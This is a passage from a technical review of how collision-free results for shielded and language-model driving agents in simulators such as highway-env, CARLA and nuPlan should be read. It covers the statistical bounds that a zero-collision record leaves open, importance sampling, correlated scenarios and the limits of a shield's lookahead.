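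An experiment by Jia and Li shows how far a good score can fall when the procedure is repeated with new practice episodes. They had a language model drive eight practice episodes, condensed the experience into at most eight written rules and gave the model those rules in the merging task. With five different sets of practice episodes, the model avoided collisions in 97 or 98 per cent of runs. Because these scores looked stable, they repeated the procedure with five new sets, and the scores were 98, 33, 3, 78 and 23 per cent.

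### Language-model drivers with a safety check

*SanDRA* tests a shielded language model in highway-env. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposes three actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first one it can verify. If none passes, the car brakes hard. The paper reports 90 runs per version, covering three road settings with ten random seeds each and three repeats. Each run lasted 6 seconds (30 steps of 0.2 seconds). For comparison, the paper also tests DiLu, an earlier language-model driver with no such shield.

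The paper gives success rates, which convert to these numbers of failed runs:

| Driver | Failed runs out of 90 | Steps spent in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 23 | Not applicable |
| Shield assuming constant speed | 18 | 7% |
| Shield assuming constant speed, plus traffic rules | 1 | 25% |
| Shield with set-based prediction | 0 | 6% |
| Shield with set-based prediction, plus traffic rules | 0 | 26% |

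The 18 failures are evidence that scripted traffic can expose a weak shield. Cars that follow the IDM speed up and brake, so a shield whose predictions assume constant speed can fail. Set-based prediction removed these failures with little extra braking.

However, the scripted cars could not have broken the assumption behind that result, because the set-based shield allows for accelerations of up to 12 m/s² and highway-env limits them to 6 m/s².

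The 90 runs also cover only 9 minutes of driving and 30 different starting situations. Many of the failures may come from these starts, because most highway-env scenarios begin with the ego vehicle closer to the car ahead than the safe-distance rule allows. In the one crash the paper illustrates, DiLu hits the car ahead after 1.6 seconds, while the shielded car begins by braking to widen the gap.

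Some of the rescues may also have depended on harder braking than any real car can achieve. highway-env has no emergency manoeuvre, so the team strengthened the "slower" action, giving it a speed step of 15 m/s and a time constant of 0.6 seconds. If the speed responds in the usual way, braking begins at 15 / 0.6 = 25 m/s², about twice what good tyres can manage and four times the limit in the shield's own calculations.

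*Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) also adds a safety check to a language model and tests it in highway-fast-v0, with 20 IDM cars and ten seeds per condition. Each run lasts 20 decisions, one per second. The paper is more cautious about what such tests show, and presents its variants as ways to study how the mechanism works, not as evidence that they are safer than other language-model drivers.

### How far caution alone goes

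A driver may achieve a low collision count in highway-env without a shield or much skill. Jia and Li compared several drivers in the merging task, with 100 seeds each. The language model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Driver | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| Script that always idles | 0% |
| Simple script that keeps its distance | 40% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 51% |
| gpt-4o-mini with irrelevant text added to its prompt | 80% |
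| gpt-4o-mini told to drive defensively and slow down if unsure | 98% |
| Script that always slows down | 98% |

Given a short, one-sentence instruction to drive defensively, the model chose "slower" 99.9 per cent of the time. A script that always chooses "slower" averaged 21 m/s, compared with 24.2 m/s for the model without the instruction. That difference is easy to miss in a results table, and a shield that often replaces the agent's action with braking would also benefit from the lower speed. A paper that reports a collision rate for a shielded agent in this task should therefore include the always-slower script as a baseline.

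The script's success depends on the scenario as well as the traffic. Jia and Li also set up highway-env with the starting positions and speeds of 54 dangerous cut-ins from the highD recordings, then let IDM drivers take over. Simple scripts crashed in 50 to 78 per cent of these cases. The drivers followed the same formula as before, but some of the starts left too little room for anyone to avoid a crash by braking.

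### The 2026 highway study

The safe reinforcement learning study by Yan and colleagues goes further than most in varying the traffic. It used CARLA rather than highway-env, but its cars are also scripted. The team gave each surrounding car one of three driving styles at random:

| Style | Wanted gap, in car lengths | Speed relative to the limit | Changes lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 30% above | Yes |
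| Normal | 2 | 30% below | No |
| Cautious | 3 | At the limit | Yes |

The two-lane tests also covered six traffic densities, from 8 cars with gaps of 20 to 30 metres to 44 cars with gaps of 5 to 10 metres. They included a wider range of driver behaviour than highway-env's built-in types offer, although the "normal" drivers are oddly slower than the cautious ones.

The speeds are low for a highway. The other cars start at 5 to 6 m/s, and the ego vehicle cannot exceed 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. At its maximum braking of 6 m/s², it can stop from that speed in 8.3 metres, so a late decision is much less dangerous than it would be at 108 km/h.

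The study also includes a human baseline from ten people who drove the ego vehicle in a driver-in-the-loop simulator, a moving seat with a virtual-reality headset. Nobody drove the surrounding cars, so the simulator adds no evidence about how people react to the agent.

In ordinary traffic, the full method had no collisions in two-lane driving, merging or highway exits. It also had none in 1,000 episodes on a three-lane road. A much simpler shield, which takes the highest-rated action that passes a safety check, also had no collisions in two-lane driving or merging, and avoided them in 99.7 per cent of exits.

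The team then let some surrounding cars force their way into the ego vehicle's lane. When the ego vehicle came close, an aggressive car did this with a probability of 1 in 9, a cautious car did it with a probability of 1 in 27, and a normal car never did it. Each car could do it at most once per episode.

| Scenario | Simple shield, ordinary traffic | Full method, ordinary traffic | Simple shield, forced lane changes | Full method, forced lane changes |
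|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 100% | 100% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging | 100% | 100% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting | 99.7% | 100% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

Safety is measured as the share of episodes without a collision. On the three-lane road, the full method's collision rate rose from zero to 13.4 per cent. In ordinary two-lane traffic, the two shields looked equally safe, but when a few drivers stopped checking for room, the simple shield crashed in 62 per cent of episodes and the full method in 7 per cent.

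## Which scenarios are sampled and what zero out of N shows

In the two-lane tests by Yan and colleagues, changing the mix of situations was enough to take the simple shield from no collisions to frequent crashes. The meaning of a zero count therefore depends on which situations the researchers sampled and how many, though the effect of the number is easier to calculate.

### The highest rate that a zero leaves open

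If episodes are independent and each has the same probability p of a collision, the probability of N episodes without a collision is (1 − p)^N. For example, an agent with a true collision rate of 1 per cent per episode has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 episodes without a collision.

The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

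(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is approximately 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Episodes, all without a collision | Exact bound | 3/N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 90 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.015% |

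*SanDRA* used 90 runs per version, Li and colleagues ran 400 episodes at each traffic density, and Kochdumper and colleagues used 2,000 scenarios. The 20,000 episodes are from the left-turn training runs by Isele and colleagues. Their policy kept changing during training, so the bound of 0.015 per cent applies to an average over many policies, not to the finished agent.

A clean record in 2,000 scenarios cannot rule out a rate of one crash in 670, but this bound is not an estimate of how often the agent crashes. The calculation uses only the scenario count, so it leaves out the shield's proof, which gives a separate reason to expect a lower rate wherever the proof's assumptions hold.

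### Hours and miles

A collision rate per episode is hard to compare with rates from outside the test, because an episode can last five seconds or five minutes. If the 2,000 scenarios lasted 12 seconds each, about as long as a highD scenario, they would total 6.7 hours of driving. Dividing 3 by 6.7 gives an upper bound of 0.45 collisions an hour, so the test does not rule out an agent that crashes every two and a quarter hours on average.

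Human drivers crash far less often. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, gives 39,254 deaths and a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles driven that year. The US National Safety Council lists NHTSA's estimate that 10.9 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes, or 3.3 per million miles. The council's own estimate, which includes unreported minor crashes, is 23.3 million vehicles, or 7.1 per million miles. The higher figure is probably the fairer comparison, because a simulator usually counts even a light touch as a collision.

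At 30 m/s, the 2,000 scenarios would cover 447 miles. Zero collisions over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to 6,700 collisions per million miles, which is about 2,000 times the police-reported human rate and more than 900 times the wider human rate.

The agent would need to drive about 900,000 miles, or four million such episodes, without a collision to bring the bound down to the police-reported rate. Deaths are even rarer, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives an early estimate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. Bringing the bound down to that rate would take 273 million miles without a death. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used this reasoning to argue that test driving alone could not show self-driving cars to be safe before people started using them.

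Simulation makes the distance easier to cover. At the average solving time that Kochdumper and colleagues report, their shield would need about two months on one computer to run four million 12-second episodes. Realistic traffic is harder to obtain. Those episodes would total more than 13,000 hours, while the 2020 Munich study had 5.1 hours of recordings.

### Ten collisions against none

A test that is too small to establish a low collision rate can still show that a shield helps. The unshielded agent in the same experiment had ten collisions in 2,000 scenarios, and the shielded agent had none. If both drove the same scenarios, the ten in which only the unshielded agent collided are the only evidence of which agent is safer.

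If the shield made no difference, either agent would be equally likely to be the one that crashed in each of those ten scenarios. The chance of the same agent crashing in all ten would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.002. Treating the two sets of runs as separate samples gives almost the same figure, but pairing them rules out the possibility that one agent happened to get easier scenarios.

The ten collisions also put an upper bound on how often the shield fails when the policy would otherwise crash. With zero failures in ten, that bound is 26 per cent, so the data support a claim that the shield prevents at least 74 per cent of this policy's crashes in such scenarios. This result is useful, but much weaker than a claim that the shield prevents all of them.

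The 2020 comparison by Krasowski and colleagues provides weaker evidence. For the two agents trained without the shield, the same calculation gives 0.125 for roughly four collisions against zero and 0.5 for two against zero, so chance could easily explain either difference. The evidence is very strong only for the agents that had learned to depend on the shield.

### Scenarios from the same recording

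All these calculations assume that episodes are independent, but scenarios cut from one recording are not. Two drivers who crossed the drone's view a few seconds apart may have had many of the same cars around them. Even scenarios that share no cars share the road, the weather and the density of traffic at that hour. If an agent gets through one of them safely, it will probably get through the others, so each adds less evidence than a scenario from somewhere new.

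Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of scenarios per recording and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a recording. Suppose 2,000 scenarios come from 50 recordings, 40 from each, and ρ is 0.1. The denominator is then 4.9, so the test is equivalent to about 408 independent scenarios, and the upper bound rises from 0.15 to 0.73 per cent. A record of zero collisions cannot be used to estimate ρ, but near misses or safe-distance violations could provide a rough estimate.

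Repeated runs raise the same problem. *SanDRA*'s 90 runs came from 30 starting situations with three repeats each. If the repeats of a situation always had the same outcome, the test would have only 30 independent results, and the bound would be 9.5 per cent instead of 3.3 per cent.

Shared recordings also make the test set less independent of the training set. Krasowski and colleagues split their scenarios at random, so both sets came from the same six sites. They found similar performance on both and took this as a sign that the agents had not overfitted. A random split can support that conclusion for those six sites, but an agent that had learned features specific to them would also do well on both sets. Holding back every recording from one or two sites would test for this, but would leave a smaller training set.

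### What a random sample leaves out

Random sampling produces situations about as often as they occur, and most driving is uneventful. If a dangerous configuration appears in one scenario in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 has an 82 per cent chance of containing none. An agent that crashes every time it meets that configuration would probably finish the test with no collisions.

Lane changes are far more common than that, but the highD tests contained few. By the end of training, the agents changed lane about once in five scenarios, twice as often as the recorded drivers. At that rate, 290 tests would include about 58 lane changes, and zero collisions in 58 lane changes gives an upper bound of 5 per cent on the collision rate per lane change. Counting all 290 tests as tests of the lane-change shield would overstate how often it was tested by a factor of about five.

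Researchers can instead build the situations they care about. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zoon, 2021) used two scenarios in the simulator CARLA. In one, the agent has to learn to drive straight, and in the other, to avoid hitting other vehicles on a straight road. Zoon tested one shield that predicts the state after each action and another that keeps the agent's actions within a range around those of a known safe policy. The agent had no collisions with either shield, during or after training. Neither scenario included a junction or a bend, so repeating them could not test how the agent handles either.

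*Towards Responsible AI* also describes two CARLA tests, one with a crossing car and one with pedestrians. The shields prevented a collision in every scenario, across varied starting positions and speeds, but the thesis does not give the number of scenarios, so a reader cannot calculate a bound on the collision rate. The thesis also reports that the system occasionally entered states in which the shield had no safe strategy left, because the shield's model rounds positions and speeds to a grid. A count of collisions does not include these states.

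A later experiment in the thesis tests a shield for a car in a car park. The car had the same start and goal each time, and the researchers drew 20 random sets of starting positions and speeds for the pedestrians. They ran each set for 20 seconds with the shield alone, with an automatic emergency brake alone, and with both. The results table has no row for collisions because the researchers designed the scenes so that the car would hit someone unless a safety system intervened.

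If none of the 20 runs with the shield ended in a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is 14 per cent, compared with 0.15 per cent for the 2,000 random scenarios. But the shield had to act in all 20 runs and only ten times in the random scenarios, so the small designed set tested its shield twice as many times.

The parking test also shows why it is useful to compare a shield with another safety system. The average distance to the nearest pedestrian was 4.1 metres with the shield and 4.2 metres with the emergency brake, a difference well within the variation between runs. The shield's advantage was a smoother ride, with about a third less jerk (sudden change in acceleration).

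A designed set of scenarios cannot give a collision rate for ordinary driving, because nobody knows how often those scenarios occur. Knowing that a shield fails in at most 14 per cent of dangerous encounters is of limited use without knowing how many such encounters occur per thousand miles.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines the advantages of both approaches. Researchers draw dangerous situations more often than they occur, then count each resulting crash at a fraction of its face value. The estimated collision rate is:

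r = (1/N) × Σ I(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

I(x_i) is 1 if episode x_i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The episode has probability p(x_i) in natural traffic and q(x_i) in the test, so weighting it by p(x_i)/q(x_i) corrects for the oversampling.

Suppose a sharp cut-in happens in one episode in 10,000, and an agent crashes in 20 per cent of cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true collision rate is 1 in 50,000 episodes. A thousand natural episodes would probably contain no cut-in, and the agent would then have zero collisions.

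Now suppose that the researchers put a cut-in into half of the 1,000 episodes.

1. The agent meets 500 cut-ins and crashes in about 100 of them.
2. Each of those crashes has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
3. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

The raw collision rate in this test is 10 per cent, 5,000 times the rate in natural traffic. The weighted rate is correct. Collecting 100 crashes in natural traffic would have taken about five million episodes.

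The method depends on knowing in advance which situations are dangerous. An episode without a cut-in has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, so a single crash in the 500 ordinary episodes would have raised the estimate about a hundredfold, to 0.2 per cent. Oversampling cut-ins makes the estimate precise for cut-ins, but the rule of three still limits what zero crashes in 500 episodes can show about all other situations.

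Accurate weights also require a good model of natural traffic. If sharp cut-ins really happen once in 1,000 episodes, the estimate in the example is ten times too low, however many episodes the researchers run.

### Safeguards in aggressive traffic

In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) used importance sampling to compare safety layers on a simulated three-lane motorway. The underlying driver followed a formula rather than a learned policy, but one of the safeguards used learning. That safeguard simulates several seconds of traffic many times and takes over only if it finds an action clearly safer than the driver's.

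The surrounding cars followed the IDM and MOBIL, the same two formulas as in highway-env, but with settings from an aggressive range. Their time gap was 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 in highway-env, so at 30 m/s they aimed to follow at roughly 9 to 15 metres. The paper's lane-change rule includes the check for benefit but not the safety check that stops highway-env's cars from cutting in sharply. The drivers' speeds also varied at random.

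Each combination of driver and safeguard ran for 15,000 rounds of up to 30 seconds, covering about 7,200 kilometres in total. Cao and colleagues then reweighted the results to match a model of natural driving.

| Driver | Safeguard | Collisions in the test | Collisions per million km, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | Brakes if the car ahead is too close | 61 | 8.0 |
| Stays in lane | Learned, braking only | 54 | 4.8 |
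| Stays in lane | Reachable set, braking and steering | 66 | 4.1 |
| Stays in lane | Learned, braking and steering | 43 | 2.4 |
| Changes lane | Reachable set, braking and steering | 106 | 2.2 |
| Changes lane | Learned, braking and steering | 78 | 1.4 |

The reachable-set safeguard, which plans for the worst case as a shield does, had 66 collisions, or 9.2 per 1,000 kilometres. The learned safeguard had 43, or 6.0 per 1,000 kilometres. The paper gives a rate of 8.2 for the reachable-set safeguard, which does not match its own count and distance. If the two safeguards had been tested on separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. They faced the same starting traffic, so the evidence for a difference is stronger if both crashed in many of the same rounds.

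Cao and colleagues give two reasons why a car with a worst-case safeguard can still crash. Surrounding cars may do something the safeguard does not account for, such as cutting in suddenly and then braking hard. But if the safeguard allowed for every such move, there might be no action that satisfies it. The reachable-set safeguard guards against hard braking ahead and, during a lane change, against a car speeding up from behind in the new lane. Its published algorithm has no step for handling a car that cuts in. After a cut-in, the ego vehicle may have no safe action, and the best it can do is brake at 4 m/s².

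Its caution about other cars also ruled out some escape maneuvers. The learned safeguard changed lanes nearly sixty times as often and braked hard 28 times, while the other safeguard braked hard 687 times.

Part of the learned safeguard's advantage may come from the simulator, where the other cars are easier to predict than human drivers would be. The safeguard predicts their motion with IDM and MOBIL, the same car-following and lane-change models that control them, and estimates each driver's settings as it goes.

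The drivers rank differently in the reweighted column than in the raw counts. With the reachable-set safeguard, the lane-changing driver had 106 collisions and the driver that stayed in lane had 66, yet the lane-changing driver's estimated natural collision rate is about half as high. Cao and colleagues explain that it moves to emptier lanes, which helps more in normal traffic. A few heavily weighted crashes may also dominate some of these estimates, and the results tables give no confidence intervals. Either way, a raw collision count from deliberately aggressive traffic is a poor guide to which agent is safer on an ordinary road.

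### Learning where the danger is

Making every car aggressive is a crude way to oversample dangerous situations, because most aggressive driving causes no harm. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding car should make a dangerous move and which move it should make. At all other times, the cars drive as they would in natural traffic.

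Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train a network for a related task, which was to make a driving agent crash as often as possible, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. The network learned the task after Feng and colleagues deleted the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3 per cent of the time steps, from the training data and joined up the rest.

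Their basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. In natural traffic, the driving model under test crashed 1.58 times in ten million drives. In the trained traffic, it crashed about 3 times in a thousand drives, roughly 20,000 times as often. After reweighting, this rate agreed with the natural one. Estimating the rate to within 30 per cent took about 91,000 drives in the trained traffic, instead of 190 million in natural traffic.

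This driving model had no shield, yet it would have had a 99.97 per cent chance of finishing 2,000 natural drives without a collision. A shielded agent could therefore match that record even if its shield did nothing.

A test that produces more crashes is not always better. In one version of the training, the raw crash rate rose steadily, but the reweighted estimate was too low. A search for the worst case could raise the raw rate further, but without weights it would not give a crash rate for natural traffic.

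### Rare-event tests in 2026

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, an October 2026 study from the University of Michigan, Liu, Wang and colleagues apply the method to a complete driving system in a town. The natural traffic has to include crashes at a realistic rate, but formulas designed to avoid crashes do not produce that rate. So the team gave each simulated driver a small chance, at each step, of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjusted these chances until the simulated crashes matched local statistics, which resulted in 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on real roads in Michigan.

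To find the dangerous moments, the method scores each possible move of each nearby car:

criticality = (natural probability of the move) × (estimated probability that it causes a crash)

It then makes the car with the highest total more likely to carry out its dangerous moves and doesn't change the other cars. An episode's weight is the product of p/q over all its steps. A move with a natural probability p of 0.001 and a test probability q of 0.5 multiplies the weight by 0.002, and two such moves multiply it by 0.000004.

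Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Over about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, the system's reweighted crash rate was 3,010 per million miles, around 1,000 times the human rate. The 447 collision-free miles in the earlier calculation could not have ruled out a rate that high.

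Some crashes happened when Autoware had right of way and did not slow down for a driver who was clearly not going to stop. Under the "legal safety" standard that many shields use, these crashes would not count against the agent.

The same study separately tested 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in. For each skill, the team divided possible situations by how much braking was needed to avoid a crash, and sampled the harder ones more densely. They left out situations that need no response and those in which no driver could avoid a crash. Autoware had no collisions in six of the skills, each tested on 36 to 84 cases with three runs per case.

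If the cases were a random sample, zero collisions in 36 cases would give an upper bound of 8 per cent on the collision rate. Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that they have 95 per cent confidence that the system has the skill. They assume that a system that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and they count fewer cases as similar when the case is harder. This is reasonable for braking, where slightly more distance makes a case slightly easier.

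The team found a counterexample in its own laps of the town. Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout while replanning its path around a merging car, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. A grid of test cases could miss such a bug even if it included nearby positions. The Autoware developers fixed the bug after the team reported it.

The team also tested two of the skills on a real Tesla running Full Self-Driving, using robotic dummies for the other car and a child. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, and the team presents the trial only as a demonstration of the method. Autoware collided in 56 and 79 per cent of its simulated runs for the same two skills. The Tesla very probably handles these situations better than Autoware, although it was tested on different cases, on a test track.

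### Test data from elsewhere

Even a large, well-weighted sample describes only the traffic it came from. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, used nuPlan's Boston recordings and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, training agents on 5,000 scenarios from one dataset and testing them on 1,000 from the other without retraining. The simulator started each scene from the recording and let the surrounding cars react.

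These agents had no shield. They were trained to make progress while keeping a "cost" below a limit, where the cost is 2 points for each step the car spends in a collision or off the road. The table shows the average cost per scenario for agents trained on nuPlan with each of the five standard methods.

| Training method | Tested on nuPlan | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| OnCRPO | 1.56 | 7.61 |
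| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.57 | 3.49 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.49 | 2.95 |
| P3O | 3.24 | 2.22 |
| CPO | 3.26 | 2.12 |

The agents' cost ranking on Waymo is the exact reverse of their ranking on nuPlan. Some neighbouring scores are too close to separate because cost varies greatly between scenarios, but the agent with the lowest cost on nuPlan clearly had the highest on Waymo. Its success rate, which measures how often it reached its destination, fell only from 92 to 90 per cent, so that figure alone would not show the change.

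Keswani and Bhattacharyya found that agents trained on Waymo generally did better on nuPlan than agents trained on nuPlan did on Waymo, and they suggest that more varied training data helps. The Waymo scenarios had more vehicles (85 on average, compared with 52), longer routes and more junctions, but only about half as many pedestrians. One exception was the TRPO-PID agent trained on Waymo, which had a cost of 1.15 on Waymo and 9.70 on nuPlan.

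A shield might reduce the effect of such a change, since its checks do not come from the training data. Its theorem holds on any road where the assumptions about other drivers hold, but those assumptions may hold less often where people drive differently. Running the Munich agents unchanged on motorway recordings from another country would show how much their collision-free record depends on German roads.

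## Episode length and the shield's lookahead

A sampled scenario tests an agent only until the episode ends, usually after less than a minute. Tests differ in their time limits and in the other events that end an episode.

| Test | Usual length | What ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 Munich lane-change study, on highD | About 12.5 s | Goal, collision or time limit |
| nuPlan | 15 s | Time limit |
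| highway-env, standard task | 40 s | Crash of the ego vehicle or time limit |
| Wang and Althoff's study, on highD | 40 s | Goal, collision, leaving the road or time limit |
| CARLA benchmark routes | Several minutes | Arrival, time limit, getting stuck or leaving the route |

The Farama Foundation's default settings for highway-env let an episode continue even if the car leaves the road. The standard task also has no destination, so reaching the time limit counts as a success, whereas in the highD tests it counts as a failure.

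According to the nuPlan documentation (2023), a run continues after a collision, and the scoring ignores the other vehicle from then on. nuPlan also allows the planner one second to compute each 0.1-second step, so a shield that runs ten times slower than real time could still complete the test.

### Crashes after the cut-off

Some mistakes take a long time to cause a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle's lane closes 600 metres ahead, and the agent never looks for a gap in the next lane. At 25 m/s, it reaches the closure after 24 seconds. A 12.5-second episode ends without a collision, almost 290 metres before the closure.

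If an agent is equally likely to make a mistake at any moment of an episode lasting L seconds, and each mistake leads to a crash h seconds later, then a fraction 1 − h/L of the crashes happen before the episode ends.

| Time from mistake to crash | 6 s episode | 12.5 s episode | 15 s episode | 40 s episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 67% | 84% | 87% | 95% |
| 5 s | 17% | 60% | 67% | 88% |
| 10 s | 0% | 20% | 33% | 75% |
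| 20 s | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Running more episodes of the same length does not help with the zeros in this table.

nuPlan has a partial remedy, a time-to-collision check. At each step, it assumes that the vehicles keep their current speed and heading, and the planner loses points if they would then collide within 0.95 seconds. This can catch a crash due just after the cut-off, but not one that is ten seconds away.

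### Restarting from someone else's driving

Each new episode also erases the consequences of the agent's earlier driving, because the ego vehicle restarts from a position and speed taken from a human driver or the simulator.

Suppose an agent lets its following distance shrink by half a metre every second. It starts an episode with the recorded driver's 35-metre gap and still has about 29 metres after 12.5 seconds, when the next episode resets the gap to another recorded driver's. Without the reset, it would hit the car ahead after 70 seconds.

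Researchers who use replay have a good reason to restart often. *Towards learning-based planning* points out that a replayed scene quickly diverges from the recording once the planner drives differently from the human. Longer episodes would reveal more of the agent's own mistakes, but this divergence would also cause more false crashes.

Short episodes can affect training too. An agent that learns in 20-second episodes has no reason to avoid a crash at 25 seconds unless the training method accounts for what happens after the cut-off. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained unshielded agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in episodes of 20 to 40 seconds. At each cut-off, they added the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, so that it would treat driving as a continuous task.

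### Agents that run out of time

An agent that waits or crawls until the time limit can finish without causing a collision. In the CARLA tests by Sisask and colleagues, agents sometimes tried to pass a car while another was coming towards them. The agent and the oncoming car braked in time, but then neither moved again. A 12.5-second test might record this as safe driving, whereas CARLA's longer routes record a blocked vehicle. The agents got stuck in 17 per cent of scenarios.

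Sisask and colleagues were trying to build a system like the one developed at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). On three sets of CARLA routes, the better of their two agents had broadly similar collision rates to Apple's, so the two would look about equally good on that measure alone. But theirs completed only 67 to 84 per cent of the route on average, compared with 97 to 99 per cent for Apple's.

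nuPlan gives a planner no points for a scenario if it makes less than 20 per cent of the human driver's progress. This rules out standing still when the human drove on, but it leaves plenty of room for slow driving. Under the weights in *Towards learning-based planning*, a planner that covers 21 per cent of the human's distance and is otherwise perfect scores 75 out of 100, about the same as the car-following formula's average.

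A paper that reports a collision rate should therefore also report how many episodes reached the goal and how many ran out of time. Collisions per completed trip would also be useful, because an agent cannot improve that figure just by waiting.

### What a 0.8-second check can miss

A shield's lookahead is usually much shorter than an episode. In the driving experiment by Kochdumper and colleagues, the shield checked the next 0.8 seconds and replanned every 0.4 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car covers 24 metres in 0.8 seconds, but it needs 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s².

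Suppose a stationary car is 40 metres ahead, the lanes on either side are full, and the policy's chosen action is to hold speed. A shield with a lookahead of only 0.8 seconds would respond as follows.

1. **40 metres left.** Holding speed would bring the ego vehicle to within 16 metres of the stationary car, so the action passes. A crash is already unavoidable, because even full braking from this point would end in an impact at 16 m/s (58 km/h).
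2. **28 metres left, 0.4 seconds later.** Holding speed would leave 4 metres, so the action passes again.
3. **16 metres left, another 0.4 seconds later.** Holding speed now fails the check. So does full braking, because the car would still cover 21 metres in 0.8 seconds. The shield has no safe action left, and if the car brakes now, it hits the other one at 25 m/s (91 km/h).

If a neighbouring lane were free, the car might still be able to swerve. Moving 2 metres sideways at 8 m/s² takes about 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels 21 metres.

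The same problem can arise behind a moving car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 3 metres apart. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 2.6 metres in 0.8 seconds, so the action passes the shield's check. But if the ego vehicle cannot respond until it replans 0.4 seconds later, it needs a gap of 12 metres to avoid a collision.

Kochdumper and colleagues' agent had no collisions in 2,000 scenarios, probably in part because its trained policy seldom got into such positions. A less careful policy with the same shield might have crashed without contradicting the theorem.

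Extending the lookahead to cover the whole 3.75-second stop would make the shield very cautious, because the predicted range of positions for another car would grow to about 112 metres with the same 8 m/s² limit.

### Plans that end safely

Kochdumper and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the guarantee beyond the lookahead.

One is to make every plan end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. The set of all such states is called an invariably safe set. For a car following another in a lane, a simple version requires enough room to brake:

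s ≤ s_j − Δ_safe(v) and v ≤ v_max

Here s is the ego vehicle's position, v is its speed, s_j is any position the car ahead could occupy, Δ_safe(v) is the safe distance at that speed, and v_max is the speed limit.

In the example with the stationary car, the ego vehicle would have to end each 0.4-second step with at least 56 metres free. It travels 12 metres per step, so the shield would let it hold its speed only while at least 68 metres remained. The shield would have intervened well before the 40-metre point.

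The other remedy is to keep a verified fail-safe manoeuvre ready. Before the car begins a plan, the shield adds a complete fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, and checks the two together. If the next check finds no safe action, the car carries out the manoeuvre already verified. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield applies the same idea with probabilities.

Both remedies usually treat standing still in a lane as safe, so the guarantee is normally one of legal safety.

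*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) combines the two remedies. The table compares its shield with three others from the Munich group.

| Shield | Length of the plan | What protects the vehicle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kochdumper and colleagues, driving | 0.8 s | Nothing in the basic shield |
| Kochdumper and colleagues, drone in a tunnel | 3 s | The plan ends with the drone at a standstill |
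| 2020 lane-change study | Up to 2.7 s | The check adds full braking, and a cruise controller takes over if no action passes |
| 2022 urban study | 0.4 s | A verified manoeuvre that ends at a standstill |

The urban shield has the shortest plans in the table, but its guarantee lasts longer than that of the 0.8-second driving shield because its proof covers an episode of any length, as long as its assumptions hold.

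### The 2022 urban study

The urban study replayed recorded traffic at three intersections in Aachen, Germany. Its shield attaches one of two fail-safe manoeuvres to each plan. The car either brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², or accelerates at 8 m/s² until it has left the intersection and then brakes. The second option is necessary because stopping in the middle of an intersection may not be safe. But accelerating at 8 m/s² would take a car from 0 to 100 km/h in 3.5 seconds, which most cars cannot do.

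The shield makes two checks. The lane check keeps the car within the invariably safe braking set. The intersection check finds where the ego vehicle's path could cross another vehicle's and calculates the earliest time the other vehicle could arrive. It treats the area as blocked from then on, even if the other driver would have given way.

Krasowski and colleagues tested agents with both checks, one check or neither. Each cell gives the share of test episodes that reached the goal, then the share in which the ego vehicle caused a collision.

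| Agent | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither check | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |
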